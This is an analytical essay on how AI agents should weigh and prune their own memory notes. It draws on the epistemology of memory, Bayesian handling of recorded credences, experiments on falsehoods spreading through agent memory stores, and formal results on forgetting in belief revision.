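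McGrath, in *Memory and Epistemic Conservatism*, argues against a stricter preservationism, under which badly formed beliefs also stay unjustified. Suppose you believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because your six-year-old son once told you so, and you have since forgotten where the belief came from. The stricter view requires you to give it up. But to you it now looks just like the rest of your historical knowledge, so dropping it alone would be arbitrary.

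An agent about to act can use McGrath's verdict, but it can't follow a rule to drop only the notes that began badly, because notes it wrote carelessly now look as good as the rest. Developers should therefore apply such a rule earlier, when they decide what the agent may write down.

### Frise's three dilemmas

Frise imagines that Smith has a justified belief whose evidence he has forgotten. A mental duplicate of Smith then comes into existence, with the same beliefs but no past. If the duplicate's belief isn't justified, two people with identical minds differ in what they are justified in believing. If it is justified, preservationism doesn't explain why, because the duplicate never formed the belief. Frise's duplicate is imaginary, but a developer can copy a memory store into a new agent in seconds. The copy has the same notes as the original and the same grounds for trusting them, so it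 should treat them the same way.

In the second dilemma, Brown once learned p from a textbook called *United States History* and has forgotten where she learned it. She now discovers that the book is mostly false. Her mental twin learned p from a different book, has also forgotten the source, and also discovers that *United States History* is mostly false. If Brown loses her justification, she loses it for a reason she can't recognize, while her twin keeps hers. If Brown keeps it, evidence too weak to support a new belief is still enough to support an old one. Frise calls this grandfathering and finds it implausible.

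If an agent keeps every unsourced note, it retains claims from a discredited website, but if it drops every note that might have come from the site, it also loses good information. The dilemma arises only because Brown forgot the source, and an agent can prevent it by recording where each note came from.

The last dilemma concerns three people who have kept the same justified belief. When asked about it, one recalls it vividly, one dimly, and one not at all. The one who recalls it dimly presumably has less justification than the one who recalls it vividly. If failing to recall the belief doesn't reduce justification, then the person who recalls it dimly also has less justification than the person who can't recall it at all. If it does reduce justification, the likely explanation is that justification requires being disposed to recall the belief. But Earl Conee and Richard Feldman had already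 proposed that this disposition is enough by itself, which would make preservationism unnecessary.

This dilemma applies less well to notes. How easily people recall something is a fairly good guide to how confident they should be in it. But when an agent searches its notes, the match score measures how closely a note fits the query, not whether the note is true.

### Theories about the present, and the case for trusting old beliefs

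Time-slice theories hold that what someone is justified in believing now depends directly only on how things are now, and that the past matters through the evidence it has left. These theories are simple, and they treat Smith and his duplicate alike.

Frise's short book *Justifying Memory* (2026) adds an argument that compares the past with the future. Nobody thinks that what you will learn tomorrow justifies believing it today. If the past counts and the future doesn't, some difference between them must explain why, and Frise finds none that works. He rejects the obvious candidate, that only the past can cause present beliefs, arguing that causation helps explain why someone holds a belief but not whether they have support for it.

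Thomas Kelly gives a counterexample to time-slice theories. Two diners each want to leave a 20% tip. One correctly works out $3.10 from a bill of $15.50. The other has a bill of $13.50, makes a mistake, and also gets $3.10. Both then forget the bill. Kelly holds that only the first is justified in believing the result, but a time-slice theory has to treat them alike. The first diner's calculation was clearly better, but two agents that each read only "tip: $3.10" in their notes cannot act on that difference.

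McGrath's own theory is conservatism, the view that if you believe p, it is prima facie rational to go on believing it. It treats the Punic Wars and Hannibal cases alike. David Christensen objects that it wrongly favours your beliefs because they are yours. He imagines a device that replaces one of your beliefs about fish with that of an expert who disagrees. He thinks you should use it, even though you have no particular reason to doubt your belief. McGrath replies that using the device is like asking the expert a question. It can be sensible to do something that will change your beliefs even though it is rational to hold them until then. Conservatism also needn't favour your own beliefs, if the underlying idea is that anyone's belief should be presumed to have been properly formed.

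The more serious worry is that someone could reach p by bad reasoning and become entitled to it just by believing it. McGrath answers that a reason to doubt can count even if the person hasn't noticed it, provided they could construct it from what they currently have in mind. Someone who remembers reasoning from the gambler's fallacy has everything needed to see the mistake, but the person with the Hannibal belief doesn't. Oddly, an agent's note loses its protection if the bad reasoning is attached but keeps it if the reasoning is left out. A developer who wanted notes to survive scrutiny could therefore strip out the reasons, which is a good argument against trusting bare notes by default.

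Generativists go further and hold that memory can give a belief justification it didn't have before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann defend this with cases of incomplete remembering, in which losing detail makes a belief more likely to be true. If an agent records the wrong minute for an outage and later shortens the note to "outage in the afternoon", the shorter note is more reliable. But whether rewriting improves a note depends on what it removes, since shortening "probably Postgres" to "Postgres" makes the claim bolder.

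### When to adopt a recorded credence

An agent that stores degrees of belief can be more exact. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Suppose a note records that the agent's credence in p was x. Let C be its present credences before it reads the note, and let G stand for the following conditions together:

- The earlier self reasoned well from its evidence.
- It lacked nothing the agent now knows that bears on p.
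- The note faithfully records x, and nobody has altered it.

The deference condition is then

C(p | note ∧ G) = x

The agent may have no idea what its earlier evidence was. But if the earlier self reasoned well, that evidence supported p to degree x, and if it lacked nothing relevant, adding what the agent knows now makes no difference. Every body of evidence E that the earlier self might have had therefore leads to x, and so does their average:

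C(p | note ∧ G) = Σ C(E | note ∧ G) · C(p | E ∧ note ∧ G) = Σ C(E | note ∧ G) · x = x

The derivation assumes that both selves weigh evidence in the same way, which may stop being true if a developer replaces the underlying model. It also assumes that, given E, the note's existence is no further evidence about p.

The agent should therefore adopt the recorded credence rather than treat it as new evidence. If the note records 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, the agent's credence should be 0.75 however often it rereads the note. A witness with independent evidence could push the odds higher, but multiplying the odds again because of the note would count the same evidence twice. A note is like testimony in that the agent needs grounds for trusting it. Once the agent has those grounds, it takes over the old credence unchanged, as it would with a memory.

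If the agent has read something since writing a note, such as a new web page, it should start from the odds recorded in the note and update them by Bayes' rule. It shouldn't update on the page if it had already read that page, or another with the same origin, before writing the note, and the odds alone don't show whether it had.

The other consequence is that each condition can fail separately, and each failure is its own reason for discounting the note. Let g be the agent's credence that G holds, given the note, and let b be what its credence in p would be if G failed. Then

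C(p | note) = g·x + (1 − g)·b

With x = 0.9, g = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the result is 0.82. If the main worry is that somebody planted the note to mislead the agent, b might be only 0.1, and the result falls to 0.74. The chance of failure is the same in both cases, so a single trust score for the note would not reflect the difference.

The remedies differ as well. If the earlier reasoning may have been poor, the agent can redo it. If a summary may have dropped a "probably", the agent can look up the original record. If someone may have altered the note, the agent should find out who can write to its store, since more thinking about databases won't help.

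### "p" and "the user said p on Monday"

Suppose the agent opens a new session on Friday and finds a single note about the database. It reads either "The project uses Postgres" or "The user said on Monday that the project uses Postgres". In the table, p is the claim that the project uses Postgres. Preservationism and conservatism apply only if the note counts as a belief the agent has kept.

| View | The note reads "p" | The note reads "the user said p on Monday" |
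| --- | --- | --- |
| Diary view | The agent may believe p if it has grounds for trusting its notes and its past judgement. | It may believe on similar grounds that the user said p. Believing p also requires grounds for trusting the user. |
| Preservationism | It may keep believing p if the belief was justified on Monday, which it can't check. | It may keep believing that the user said p. Whether p is true is a further question. |
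| Time-slice theory | It may believe p as far as its present evidence supports p, whatever the note's history. | The same holds, but the present evidence now includes a source and a date. |
| Conservatism | It may keep believing p until it has a special reason to doubt it. | It may keep believing that the user said p, with no presumption in favour of p. |
| Generativism | It may believe p if writing and rereading notes is a reliable process, even if it never believed p before. | It may believe that the user said p on the same condition. |
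| Deference condition | It can't simply adopt a credence, because the note records none. | It can be nearly certain that the user said p if it trusts the note, and then has to weigh the user's reliability. |

The views differ mostly about the bare note. They largely agree about the longer one, because they all separate what the agent heard from whether it was true. Teroni makes a related distinction for people, arguing that remembering an event and remembering a fact need different accounts of justification. The longer note is only a sentence about an event, but like a memory of an event, it includes where the information came from.

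The extra words matter when the agent gets new information. If it learns that the user was looking at a different project on Monday, it can discount the longer note, but with only the bare note it is in Brown's position. If the user mentions Postgres again on Friday, the longer note shows that the same person is repeating a claim. With only the bare note, the agent could mistake the repetition for agreement between two sources.

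The longer note also leaves something out, which is whether the agent believed the user. On Monday the agent may have checked the configuration files and found that the user was wrong. If on Friday it read only the user's statement, it would return to a claim it had already rejected. The note should therefore also record the agent's credence at the time and what it had checked.

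## Errors that grow when an agent rereads its own conclusions

An agent's credence should stay the same no matter how often it rereads a note recording that credence. If it treats each reading as a new report, it becomes more confident without new evidence. Its next note then records the inflated confidence, and rereading that note can increase the error further.

### One report counted three times

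Suppose an agent starts with even odds that the project uses Postgres, then finds support for this in a wiki page that is right 70% of the time. By the odds rule, the page multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the agent's credence becomes 0.7. If the agent counts the same page three times, the odds rise to about 12.7 to 1 and its credence to 0.93. If it counts the page ten times, its credence rises above 0.999.

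This error matters when better evidence arrives. If the user, who is right 90% of the time, then denies that the project uses Postgres, the agent's credence should fall from 0.7 to 0.21. If the agent has counted the wiki page three times, its credence falls only to 0.59, so it still believes the wiki.

Few agents would count three identical copies of a page as three pieces of evidence, but copies in memory can be harder to recognize. On Monday the agent writes "Wiki: project uses Postgres". On Tuesday it condenses its notes into a summary with the line "Database: Postgres". On Wednesday it works out that the nightly backup needs Postgres's export tool, and writes that down too. A search on Thursday returns all three notes. They have different dates and wording, and only one mentions the wiki, so they look like three independent records that agree.

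The remedy is to count each origin once. Every derived note needs a list of the original reports behind it. When the agent reads several notes, it combines their lists, removes repeats and multiplies the odds once for each report that remains:

odds after = odds before × product of mᵢ over all i in O(N₁) ∪ O(N₂) ∪ … ∪ O(Nₖ)

Here O(N) is the set of original reports behind note N, and mᵢ is the multiplier for report i. Suppose one note rests on the user and the wiki, another rests on the wiki and a log file, and each of the three sources is right 70% of the time. Counting each source once gives a credence of 0.93. Multiplying the odds from the two notes would count the wiki twice and give 0.97.

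Counting each origin once still assumes that the origins are independent, which is false if the wiki's editor got the information from the user. Under this rule, an agent also can't gain confidence just by reaching the same conclusion again. A second attempt may catch a mistake in the first, but it can't raise the agent's credence above what the original reports support.

### A lesson with no new evidence in it

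*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a note changes a model's decision when the model already has all the evidence behind the note. The study used 256 invented settings, each with a recurring task (such as exporting data) and two tools that could do it. A log covered the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%.

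In the main condition, a scripted agent used the better tool, which failed by chance. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then saw the log, the result of the failed run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

Across 11 models, the new sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place. In both cases, they had the same log and the same information about one more failure of the better tool. That failure should hardly matter, because if the tool had worked in 211 of 240 runs, its success rate would drop only from 87.9% to 87.6%.

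Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points when the log left open whether failures were independent, and 4 points when it ruled out any connection between them. When independence was left open, a recent failure could reasonably suggest a continuing fault, but the models also saw that failure in the sessions without the lesson.

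Either double counting or bad advice could explain this result. In the three harmful lessons that Nakayashiki prints, the advice was to switch tools after an error within a run, but the later session applied it to its first choice of tool in the next run. The study had no condition in which a note only restated the failure, so it can't separate the two explanations. Lucky successes by the worse tool did little harm. After them, sessions chose that tool in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

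Better instructions for writing memories reduced the problem. The original instructions came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that uses separate prompts for successes and failures. Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and the rate fell to 7.5%. A single prompt for both outcomes, which let the model conclude that nothing needed to change, lowered the rate to 3.1%. Neither version made much difference for Mistral Large 4, whose rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

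### What 150 rounds of rereading do

In that experiment each lesson was read once. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent keeps writing answers and reading them back. The store starts with ten records about a figure for an invented company, which the model can't know from its training. Some records give the true figure and the others give a version with one digit changed. At each of 150 steps, a program retrieves eight records at random, asks the model for the figure and adds the model's answer to the store as a new record. The program never deletes anything, no outside information arrives, and no attacker plants false records.

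The main quantity is the copy function γ(φ). If a share φ of the eight retrieved records is false, γ(φ) is the probability that the model gives a false answer. Let f be the false share of the whole store and n the number of records in it. Averaging γ(φ) over the random retrievals gives γ_eff(f), the overall chance that the next record is false. The expected change in f at one step is then

(n·f + γ_eff(f)) / (n + 1) − f = (γ_eff(f) − f) / (n + 1)

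Chen and colleagues use the continuous version, called the drift equation:

df/dt = (γ_eff(f) − f) / n

When a model writes its answers to the store, the fraction of false records rises on average if its answers are false more often than the existing records are, and falls if they are false less often. A model that repeated one retrieved record at random would leave this fraction unchanged on average. Each new record has less effect as the store grows.

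The share of false records also stays below 1, because the store keeps its true records. If nine of the ten starting records are false, 150 more false answers bring the false share to 159/160, or 0.9938. A random retrieval of eight records would then include the one true record only 5% of the time.

Such a store may therefore still contain the true answer even when the score is low. In stores that were 90% false, four models answered correctly 12–23% of the time when asked once. When Chen and colleagues repeated the retrieval eight times, at least one answer was right for 62–75% of the questions.

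### Runs end near one extreme or the other

Chen and colleagues first did 15 runs with five open models, starting each run with nine false records out of ten. Eight runs ended with a false share of at most 0.31, and the other seven ended at 0.51 or higher. Of 220 later runs on 44 new topics, 39 ended in the low group, 173 in the high group and 8 in between. The average false share was 0.16 in the low group and 0.95 in the high group. The average over all 220 runs was 0.79, but only 8% of them ended within 0.10 of it.

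Two runs with Gemma 3 27B ended very differently, although seven of the first eight retrieved records were false in both. In one run, the model gave the true figure at the first step and in 148 of 150 steps overall, and finished with a false share of 0.07. In the other, it gave the false figure at the first step and 146 times overall, and finished with its false share at the ceiling.

The store doesn't need to start out mostly false, as these results for Gemma show:

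| False share at the start | Runs | Runs that ended mostly false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20 | 50% |
| 30% | 20 | 70% |
| 50% | 20 | 75% |
| 90% | 44 | 68% |

The first row is the most worrying. Only one of the ten starting records is false, yet half of the runs ended mostly false. Counting each origin once would have kept the agent on the true figure, because every later answer goes back to the same ten records. It wouldn't help when nine of the ten are false, because even a careful reader with no other information would then believe the false figure.

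The gap in the middle arises because models give false answers more often when more of the records they retrieve are false, which pushes a store towards whichever kind of record, true or false, is more common. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a simulated reader that gave a false answer 30% of the time regardless of what it retrieved, 113 of 300 runs ended in the gap.

The copy function predicts how often each model ends up on the false side, but only if measured on enough topics. When Chen and colleagues measured it on three topics, a simulation predicted that 9% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, but 68% did. When they measured it on half of the 44 topics, predictions for the other half were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average.

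The drift equation doesn't predict the outcome of a run. For four of the five models, the average drift at the start was towards the truth, yet most of their runs ended mostly false. The direction of change after two steps matched the final outcome in 12 of the 15 original runs, and Chen and colleagues can't explain why the outcome is settled so early. Differences between topics accounted for 58% of the variation in the final false share, while differences between models accounted for only 6%.

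### Real facts and larger models

Models often have some knowledge that contradicts a false record. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 36 places and their capitals from the database Wikidata, using another real capital as the false answer. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models repeated the false answer 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. With invented companies, they repeated it every time.

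Whether falsehoods spread still depended on a threshold. When the share of false records, f, is small, a retrieval of eight records includes a false one with a probability of about 8f. If the model copies a lone false record with probability γ(1/8), its next answer is false with a probability of about 8f·γ(1/8). This is more than f when γ(1/8) is greater than 1/8. Chen and colleagues derive the same threshold from their equation, and it correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs with real facts.

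They expected larger models to do better, and predicted that fewer than half of the runs would end mostly false. They tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented companies, starting with nine false records. GPT-4o ended mostly false in 14 of 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 20. OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models by then, and it is unclear how those would do. The differences between models in Nakayashiki's study suggest that the newer models may not all behave alike.

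### Early checks work better than late ones

Chen and colleagues tried four ways of keeping the store accurate. The first was to replace 15 of the 150 answers with verified true ones. Adding a true record to a store of n records multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1), so each addition lowers the share more when the store is small. Adding 15 true records to a store of 10 cuts the false share to 40% of its previous value, while adding them to a store of 145 cuts it only to 91%.

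| When the true answers arrive | Share of runs that ended mostly false |
| --- | --- |
| In the first 15 steps | 20% |
| Evenly spaced | 33% |
| In the last 15 steps | 40% |
| Never | 47% |

With 45 true answers, 7% of runs ended mostly false if the true answers came first and 47% if they came last, which was no better than with none. These percentages are rough because they come from three topics with five models each. On the 44 new topics, 79% of runs without true answers ended mostly false, compared with 47% on the original three. But order had the same effect on the new topics. In 220 runs for each schedule, stores that got their true answers early finished with the lowest false share, and stores that got them late finished with the highest.

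The second method was a consistency gate, which stores an answer only if it agrees with most of the retrieved records. It helped or did no harm in all five models when one starting record in ten was false. When nine in ten were false, it blocked true answers and let false ones in. In a further test on seven new topics, the gate raised three models' average false shares from 0.73, 0.75 and 0.93 to 0.99. The gate was very simple, so this result may not apply to memory systems that also consider other factors, such as how recent a record is.

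Marking each record with its origin had mixed effects. It lowered one model's rate of copying falsehoods from 0.80 to 0.22 but raised another's from 0.31 to 0.58. The marks helped consistently only when they indicated which records were true. When the marks were scrambled, all five models' results were closer to those with misleading marks than to those with accurate ones. To count each origin once, an agent also needs to know which earlier records an answer came from, which a mark identifying only the author doesn't show.

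The last method replaced one of the eight retrieved records with the model's own previous answer. It made no clear difference when most of the starting records were false.

### The results depend on random retrieval

Most memory systems rank notes by their similarity to the query instead of retrieving them at random. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of ranking with two models and ten topics each. When one in ten records was false at the start, switching from random retrieval to ranking reduced the share of runs that ended with mostly false records from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were false, the share rose from 93% to 100%.

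The reason seems to be that ranking kept returning the same records. In one check, it returned the same eight on 59 consecutive steps, so the model never reread its new answers. Ranking also couldn't favour the true records, because the question contains neither the true figure nor the altered one. None of the three ranking methods examined could meaningfully separate a true record from a copy with one digit changed.

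They also tried filling some of the eight places by rank and the rest at random, with one record in ten false at the start. The share of runs that ended mostly false was 45% with no places filled by rank, 35% with two, 15% with four, 20% with six and 0% with all eight. Users phrase their questions in different ways, so a real agent probably falls somewhere between these extremes.

The ceiling applies only if nothing is deleted or overwritten. *Belief Memory* proposes storing several candidate conclusions with probabilities, but nobody has yet tested whether this would prevent the drift in this loop. A real agent also receives new reports from users and tools, which could correct errors in the store or add more.

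### Deleting the error may not remove it

Chen and colleagues' agent only answers a question, but most agents also act on their notes, and those actions can bring a deleted error back. Suppose an agent's first successful test run happened to follow a restart of the staging server, and the agent writes the rule "Restart the server before testing." It then restarts the server before every later run. A developer deletes the rule, but when the agent next reviews its past runs, it notices that all the successful ones began with a restart and writes the rule again. Its records contain no successful run without a restart, which would have shown that the rule was unnecessary.

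Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They propose keeping the records of past runs but not the rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves relevant runs, writes temporary guidance if that seems useful, and discards it afterwards.

They compared four kinds of memory using three models and three sets of tasks: household chores in a text-based game, online shopping and simple science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks before a final test on new tasks.

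| What the agent keeps | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Past runs, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Past runs only | 53.5% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |
| Past runs and rules | 49.3% |

A more direct comparison varied only whether the agent kept its guidance or discarded it. The model Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 54.7% of household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Both models also did better on the shopping tasks when they discarded the guidance.

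Keeping rules did harm, but these results don't establish that error reproduction was the cause, since a bad rule can do damage just by staying in memory. To look for reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged rules whose use correlated with lower success. In most of the six settings they examined, rules written from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could have produced the same pattern, because an agent would retrieve similar rules for them and often fail whether or not the rules were wrong.

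Rules can help an agent if they are correct. On 30 tasks in a simulated set of everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect ones. For the agent that kept only rules, having another model screen new rules before they were stored raised success on the shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0%. But for the agent with temporary guidance, adding a fixed set of screened rules lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

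### Surviving a rewrite

Some agents keep a single summary that they rewrite after every step, rather than separate records. Each new version depends on the last, so an error can survive even when the agent has just seen evidence against it.

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces two such errors through one episode of a science game. The agent was in the kitchen with an empty metal pot, but its summary placed it in the bathroom and listed the pot's contents as an unknown substance. After an observation that contradicted both claims, the agent corrected its location but not the contents of the pot. The error about the pot lasted through several more rewrites, although the agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The claim then became vague and disappeared without the agent ever recording that the pot was empty. The location error, which the agent had corrected, later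 returned.

This differs from counting one report several times, because the agent had new evidence and failed to use it. Choi and colleagues chose the episode after the fact, and the agent used a small model with 3 billion parameters, so the episode shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

Choi and colleagues' main experiment compared four additions to the agent's training. The most successful one trained the model to predict rewards, which raised the average score on new science tasks from 45.2 to 49.0. Another discouraged the model from reacting strongly to changes in the previous summary, and raised the score to 48.6. They didn't measure whether either addition made false claims disappear sooner, and the higher scores don't show whether it did. A summary that dropped errors by forgetting most of its contents would also lose useful facts.

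### When the agent stops trying

An agent can keep a false belief without double-counting or ignoring evidence. For example, if it wrongly believes that a tool is broken, it stops using the tool and so never sees it work.

Suppose a tool succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent has a fallback that it knows succeeds 60% of the time. The agent starts with a Beta(2, 1) distribution for the tool's success rate, which has a mean of 0.67, so it tries the tool first. If this attempt fails, which happens 20% of the time, the estimate falls to 2/4, or 0.5, and the agent switches to the fallback. It then has no reason to try the tool again, so the estimate stays at 0.5 and the agent keeps using the worse option.

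Overrating a tool, unlike underrating it, tends to correct itself, because the agent keeps using the tool, sees it fail and lowers its estimate. Over time, an agent that always picks what looks best will therefore hold more beliefs that are too pessimistic than too optimistic. Nakayashiki's lessons could start such a process by turning an agent away from a good tool after one chance failure, but the study stopped at the next choice and didn't run the tools.

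In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) found false beliefs in the notes of agents that explored a simulated island. Thirteen agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours there without an assigned task. Their working context and the island reset every hour, but their notes carried over. Cloos and colleagues then gave them specific goals and compared them with agents that had no notes.

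The notes were useful overall. Agents with notes got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for agents without them. But when the task was to build the tallest possible tower, two of the agents with notes stacked only four blocks, fewer than any agent without notes. One of the weaker tower builders, agent 7, had written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of this belief and gave the agent five one-hour attempts. Its towers were significantly taller than those of an identical copy that still had the belief.

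Agent 12's notes had a gap rather than a known false belief. It was the only agent that never recorded how to climb onto raised platforms by combining jumping and moving, and it never reached one during its 30 hours of exploration or in the later tests. It spent most of its time arranging blocks into patterns on the ground.

Another agent recovered from a false belief by testing it. It had recorded as fact that a certain rock could not be placed, but later it tried again from a greater height and succeeded. It then used the rock to climb higher.

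Agents can make such retries a regular habit. Wang and colleagues' agent does this when it chooses how to use its past runs, by adding a bonus to options it has rarely tried. In simplified form, each option gets the score

r + c·√(ln N / n)

where r is its average result so far, N is the number of similar past attempts, n is how many of them used this option, and c sets the size of the bonus. In the tool example, suppose the agent has tried the tool once and the fallback nine times, and c is 0.2. The tool scores 0.5 + 0.30 = 0.80 and the fallback scores 0.6 + 0.10 = 0.70, so the agent gives the tool another chance. Two successes in a row would raise its estimate to 4/6, or 0.67, which is above the fallback even without the bonus.

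The wording of a note about a failure affects whether the agent will try again. An agent that reads "The export tool is broken" has no reason to retry, but one that reads "The export tool timed out at 15:00 on Tuesday" can see by Thursday that another attempt is probably worthwhile.

Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could share their discoveries, since different agents recorded different false beliefs. This would work best if each agent tried things for itself before reading the others' notes. Otherwise one agent's bad experience could stop all of them from trying, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. For actions too risky to retry, such as a command that might delete data, an agent can ask the people who maintain the tool, because their evidence doesn't depend on what the agent chose to try.

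## What can be forgotten without loss

To count each origin once, an agent needs the original reports or at least a record of them. If it receives a hundred reports a day, it has 36,500 after a year. It can't reread them all before each decision, so it has to drop some or compress them. Dropping or compressing reports is harmless if the agent will respond to every later report as it would have with its full records.

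### Keeping the reports or keeping the ranking

The agent could store the reports in order, or only the ranking of situations that the reports produced. The ranking doesn't get longer as reports come in, but each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of situations it ranks.

*Representing states in iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2023) compares four ways of storing a ranking of situations by plausibility. The bulkiest lists every pair of situations in which one is at least as plausible as the other. A list with one statement per rank is shorter when many situations are tied. A history of natural revisions is about as compact as the list of ranks, because each natural revision adds at most one rank. The most compact is a history of lexicographic revisions, in which the newest report takes precedence and older ones only break ties. The other three can be converted into it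 with a limited increase in size, but converting back can take exponentially more space.

If an agent hears twenty reports that each answer a different question, lexicographic revision gives every situation its own rank. The agent can then store twenty lines of history instead of a list of more than a million ranks. But the history grows with every report, even one that only repeats an earlier report.

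### When the oldest report adds nothing

Liberatore (2024), in *Can we forget how we learned?*, proves exactly when an agent can drop the oldest report from a lexicographic history. Let S₁ be the oldest report and S₂ to Sₘ the later ones, and suppose that the agent had no views before S₁. Now form every combination

Q = ±S₂ ∧ ±S₃ ∧ … ∧ ±Sₘ

where ± means that the report appears either as it is or negated. Dropping S₁ leaves the ranking unchanged if and only if S₁ is equivalent to a disjunction of some of these combinations, that is, to "this one, or that one, or …".

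*Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (Liberatore, 2025) explains this intuitively. The later reports sort the situations into groups, one for each combination of true and false reports, and leave the situations within a group tied. S₁ matters only if it breaks a tie by being true in some situations of a group and false in others. Otherwise S₁ has no effect, whether the later reports agree with it or contradict it, because they take precedence and already separate everything that it separates.

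With a single later report S₂, the only combinations are S₂ and ¬S₂, which leaves four cases where the agent can drop S₁:

- S₁ contradicts itself.
- S₁ is trivially true.
- S₁ is equivalent to S₂.
- S₁ is equivalent to ¬S₂.

Forgetting an older report can change what an agent later believes, even if a newer report implies the older one. Suppose the user says "Postgres" (p) and later "Postgres, and the server is up" (p ∧ s). A summary would probably include only the second message, since it contains the first. If the server then turns out to be down, an agent that kept both messages still believes p. An agent that kept only the second has no view on the database, because lexicographic revision treats that message as a single claim that proved false.

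With more than one later report, S₁ can be redundant even if it resembles none of them. If an agent hears "p if and only if s", then p, then ¬s, the last two reports put each of the four situations in its own group, so no ties remain for the first report to break. For the same reason, the agent can drop S₁ once later reports have given a plain yes or no to every question S₁ mentions. If all the agent's notes are plain answers, it can keep only the newest note on each question.

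### The cost of checking

Without such a shortcut, the check can be slow. Liberatore proves that it is coNP-complete, even with only two reports. One pair of situations that the oldest report separates and the later ones leave tied is enough to show that the oldest report can't be forgotten without loss, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that it can. Liberatore also shows how to translate the check into a standard satisfiability problem, and notes that modern solvers can often handle large ones.

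The check is fast for two reports containing only Horn clauses, which include rules such as "if a and b, then c". It becomes coNP-complete again when the number of such reports is unlimited, and Liberatore leaves open whether the check is hard for three.

The 2025 paper shows that, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, the check is even harder when a history mixes different revision rules. It is then at least as hard as deciding, for two unrelated formulas, whether the first can be true and the second can't. This holds even for one natural revision followed by one "severe" revision, which also merges some of the ranks. To compare two situations under lexicographic revision, an agent only has to see which reports are true in each, but under natural or restrained revision it may also have to find the most plausible situations where a report is true.

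### When a source loses its credibility

Liberatore also proves that a redundant report stays redundant no matter how many reports the agent adds. These theorems don't cover an agent that takes back a report because its source turned out to be unreliable. The following derivation, which is not Liberatore's, shows that the guarantee fails in that case.

Suppose the user said p and a web page later said ¬p. The user's report is equivalent to the negation of the page's, so by the theorem it is redundant, and the agent deletes it. The agent then learns that the page describes a different project. If it had kept both reports, it would now set the page aside and return to believing p. But the deleted report was its only ground for p, so it has no view on p.

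The page might also lose only some of its credibility, so that the agent now ranks it below the user. The agent with the shortened history has only the page as evidence, so it believes the opposite of what the full history supports.

| What the agent learns about the page | Belief with both reports | Belief after deleting the user's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | ¬p | ¬p |
| It describes another project | p | No view |
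| It is less reliable than the user | p | ¬p |

The same thing can happen when the reports agree. If the user says p and p later appears on the page too, the user's report is redundant. If the agent deletes that report and then stops trusting the page, it loses a belief that nobody disputed. It could instead merge the two reports into a note that names no source, "Project uses Postgres", and keep p when it stops trusting the page. But it would also keep p if the user then admitted to guessing.

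More generally, let T be the set of later reports that the agent will never take back or rerank. Dropping S₁ is safe, whatever other reports the agent takes back, if and only if S₁ is redundant given T alone. The condition is necessary because the agent might have to take back everything outside T. It is sufficient because a report that is redundant given T stays redundant when other reports are added. If every source might lose its credibility, T is empty, and the agent can safely drop only reports that are trivial or contradictory. Forgetting that is harmless under a fixed ranking of sources can therefore be harmful when the ranking can change.

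Redundancy in Liberatore's sense also depends on strict priority. If an agent weighs reports by Bayes' rule, a second report can change its credence even when no source loses credibility. Agreement from a second independent source that is right 70% of the time raises a credence from 0.7 to 0.84.

Deleting overruled reports also distorts a source's track record. Suppose a source gave ten answers, seven of them right, and the agent deleted the three wrong ones after discovering the errors. Starting from the Beta(2, 1) distribution used earlier, the agent should estimate the source's reliability at 9/13, or 0.69, but from the surviving notes it would estimate 9/10. In Singleton and Booth's example with the two doctors, an agent that had deleted Doctor A's false report about patient 1 would no longer know whom to believe about patient 2.

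### Operators that carry their history

Some revision operators are designed to retain more information. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2017), in *Putting More Dynamics in Revision with Memory*, compare two operators on a sequence like this one: an agent hears p, then s, then that they are not both true. With an ordinary distance-based operator, which uses only the current beliefs, the agent concludes that exactly one of them is true. With the memory-based version, the agent concludes that s is true and p is false, because s was reported more recently. But this version stores a ranking without any sources, so the agent cannot later remove one source's contribution.

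Rewriting a history can also mix up sources. Liberatore's 2021 paper showed that an agent can rewrite a mixed sequence of revisions as a purely lexicographic one. Suppose an agent would still believe the server was up if it learned that the project didn't use Postgres. If it then reads in the wiki that the project doesn't use Postgres and applies natural revision, the effect is the same as lexicographic revision by "not Postgres, and the server is up". The new entry gives the right ranking, but the claim about the server didn't come from the wiki.

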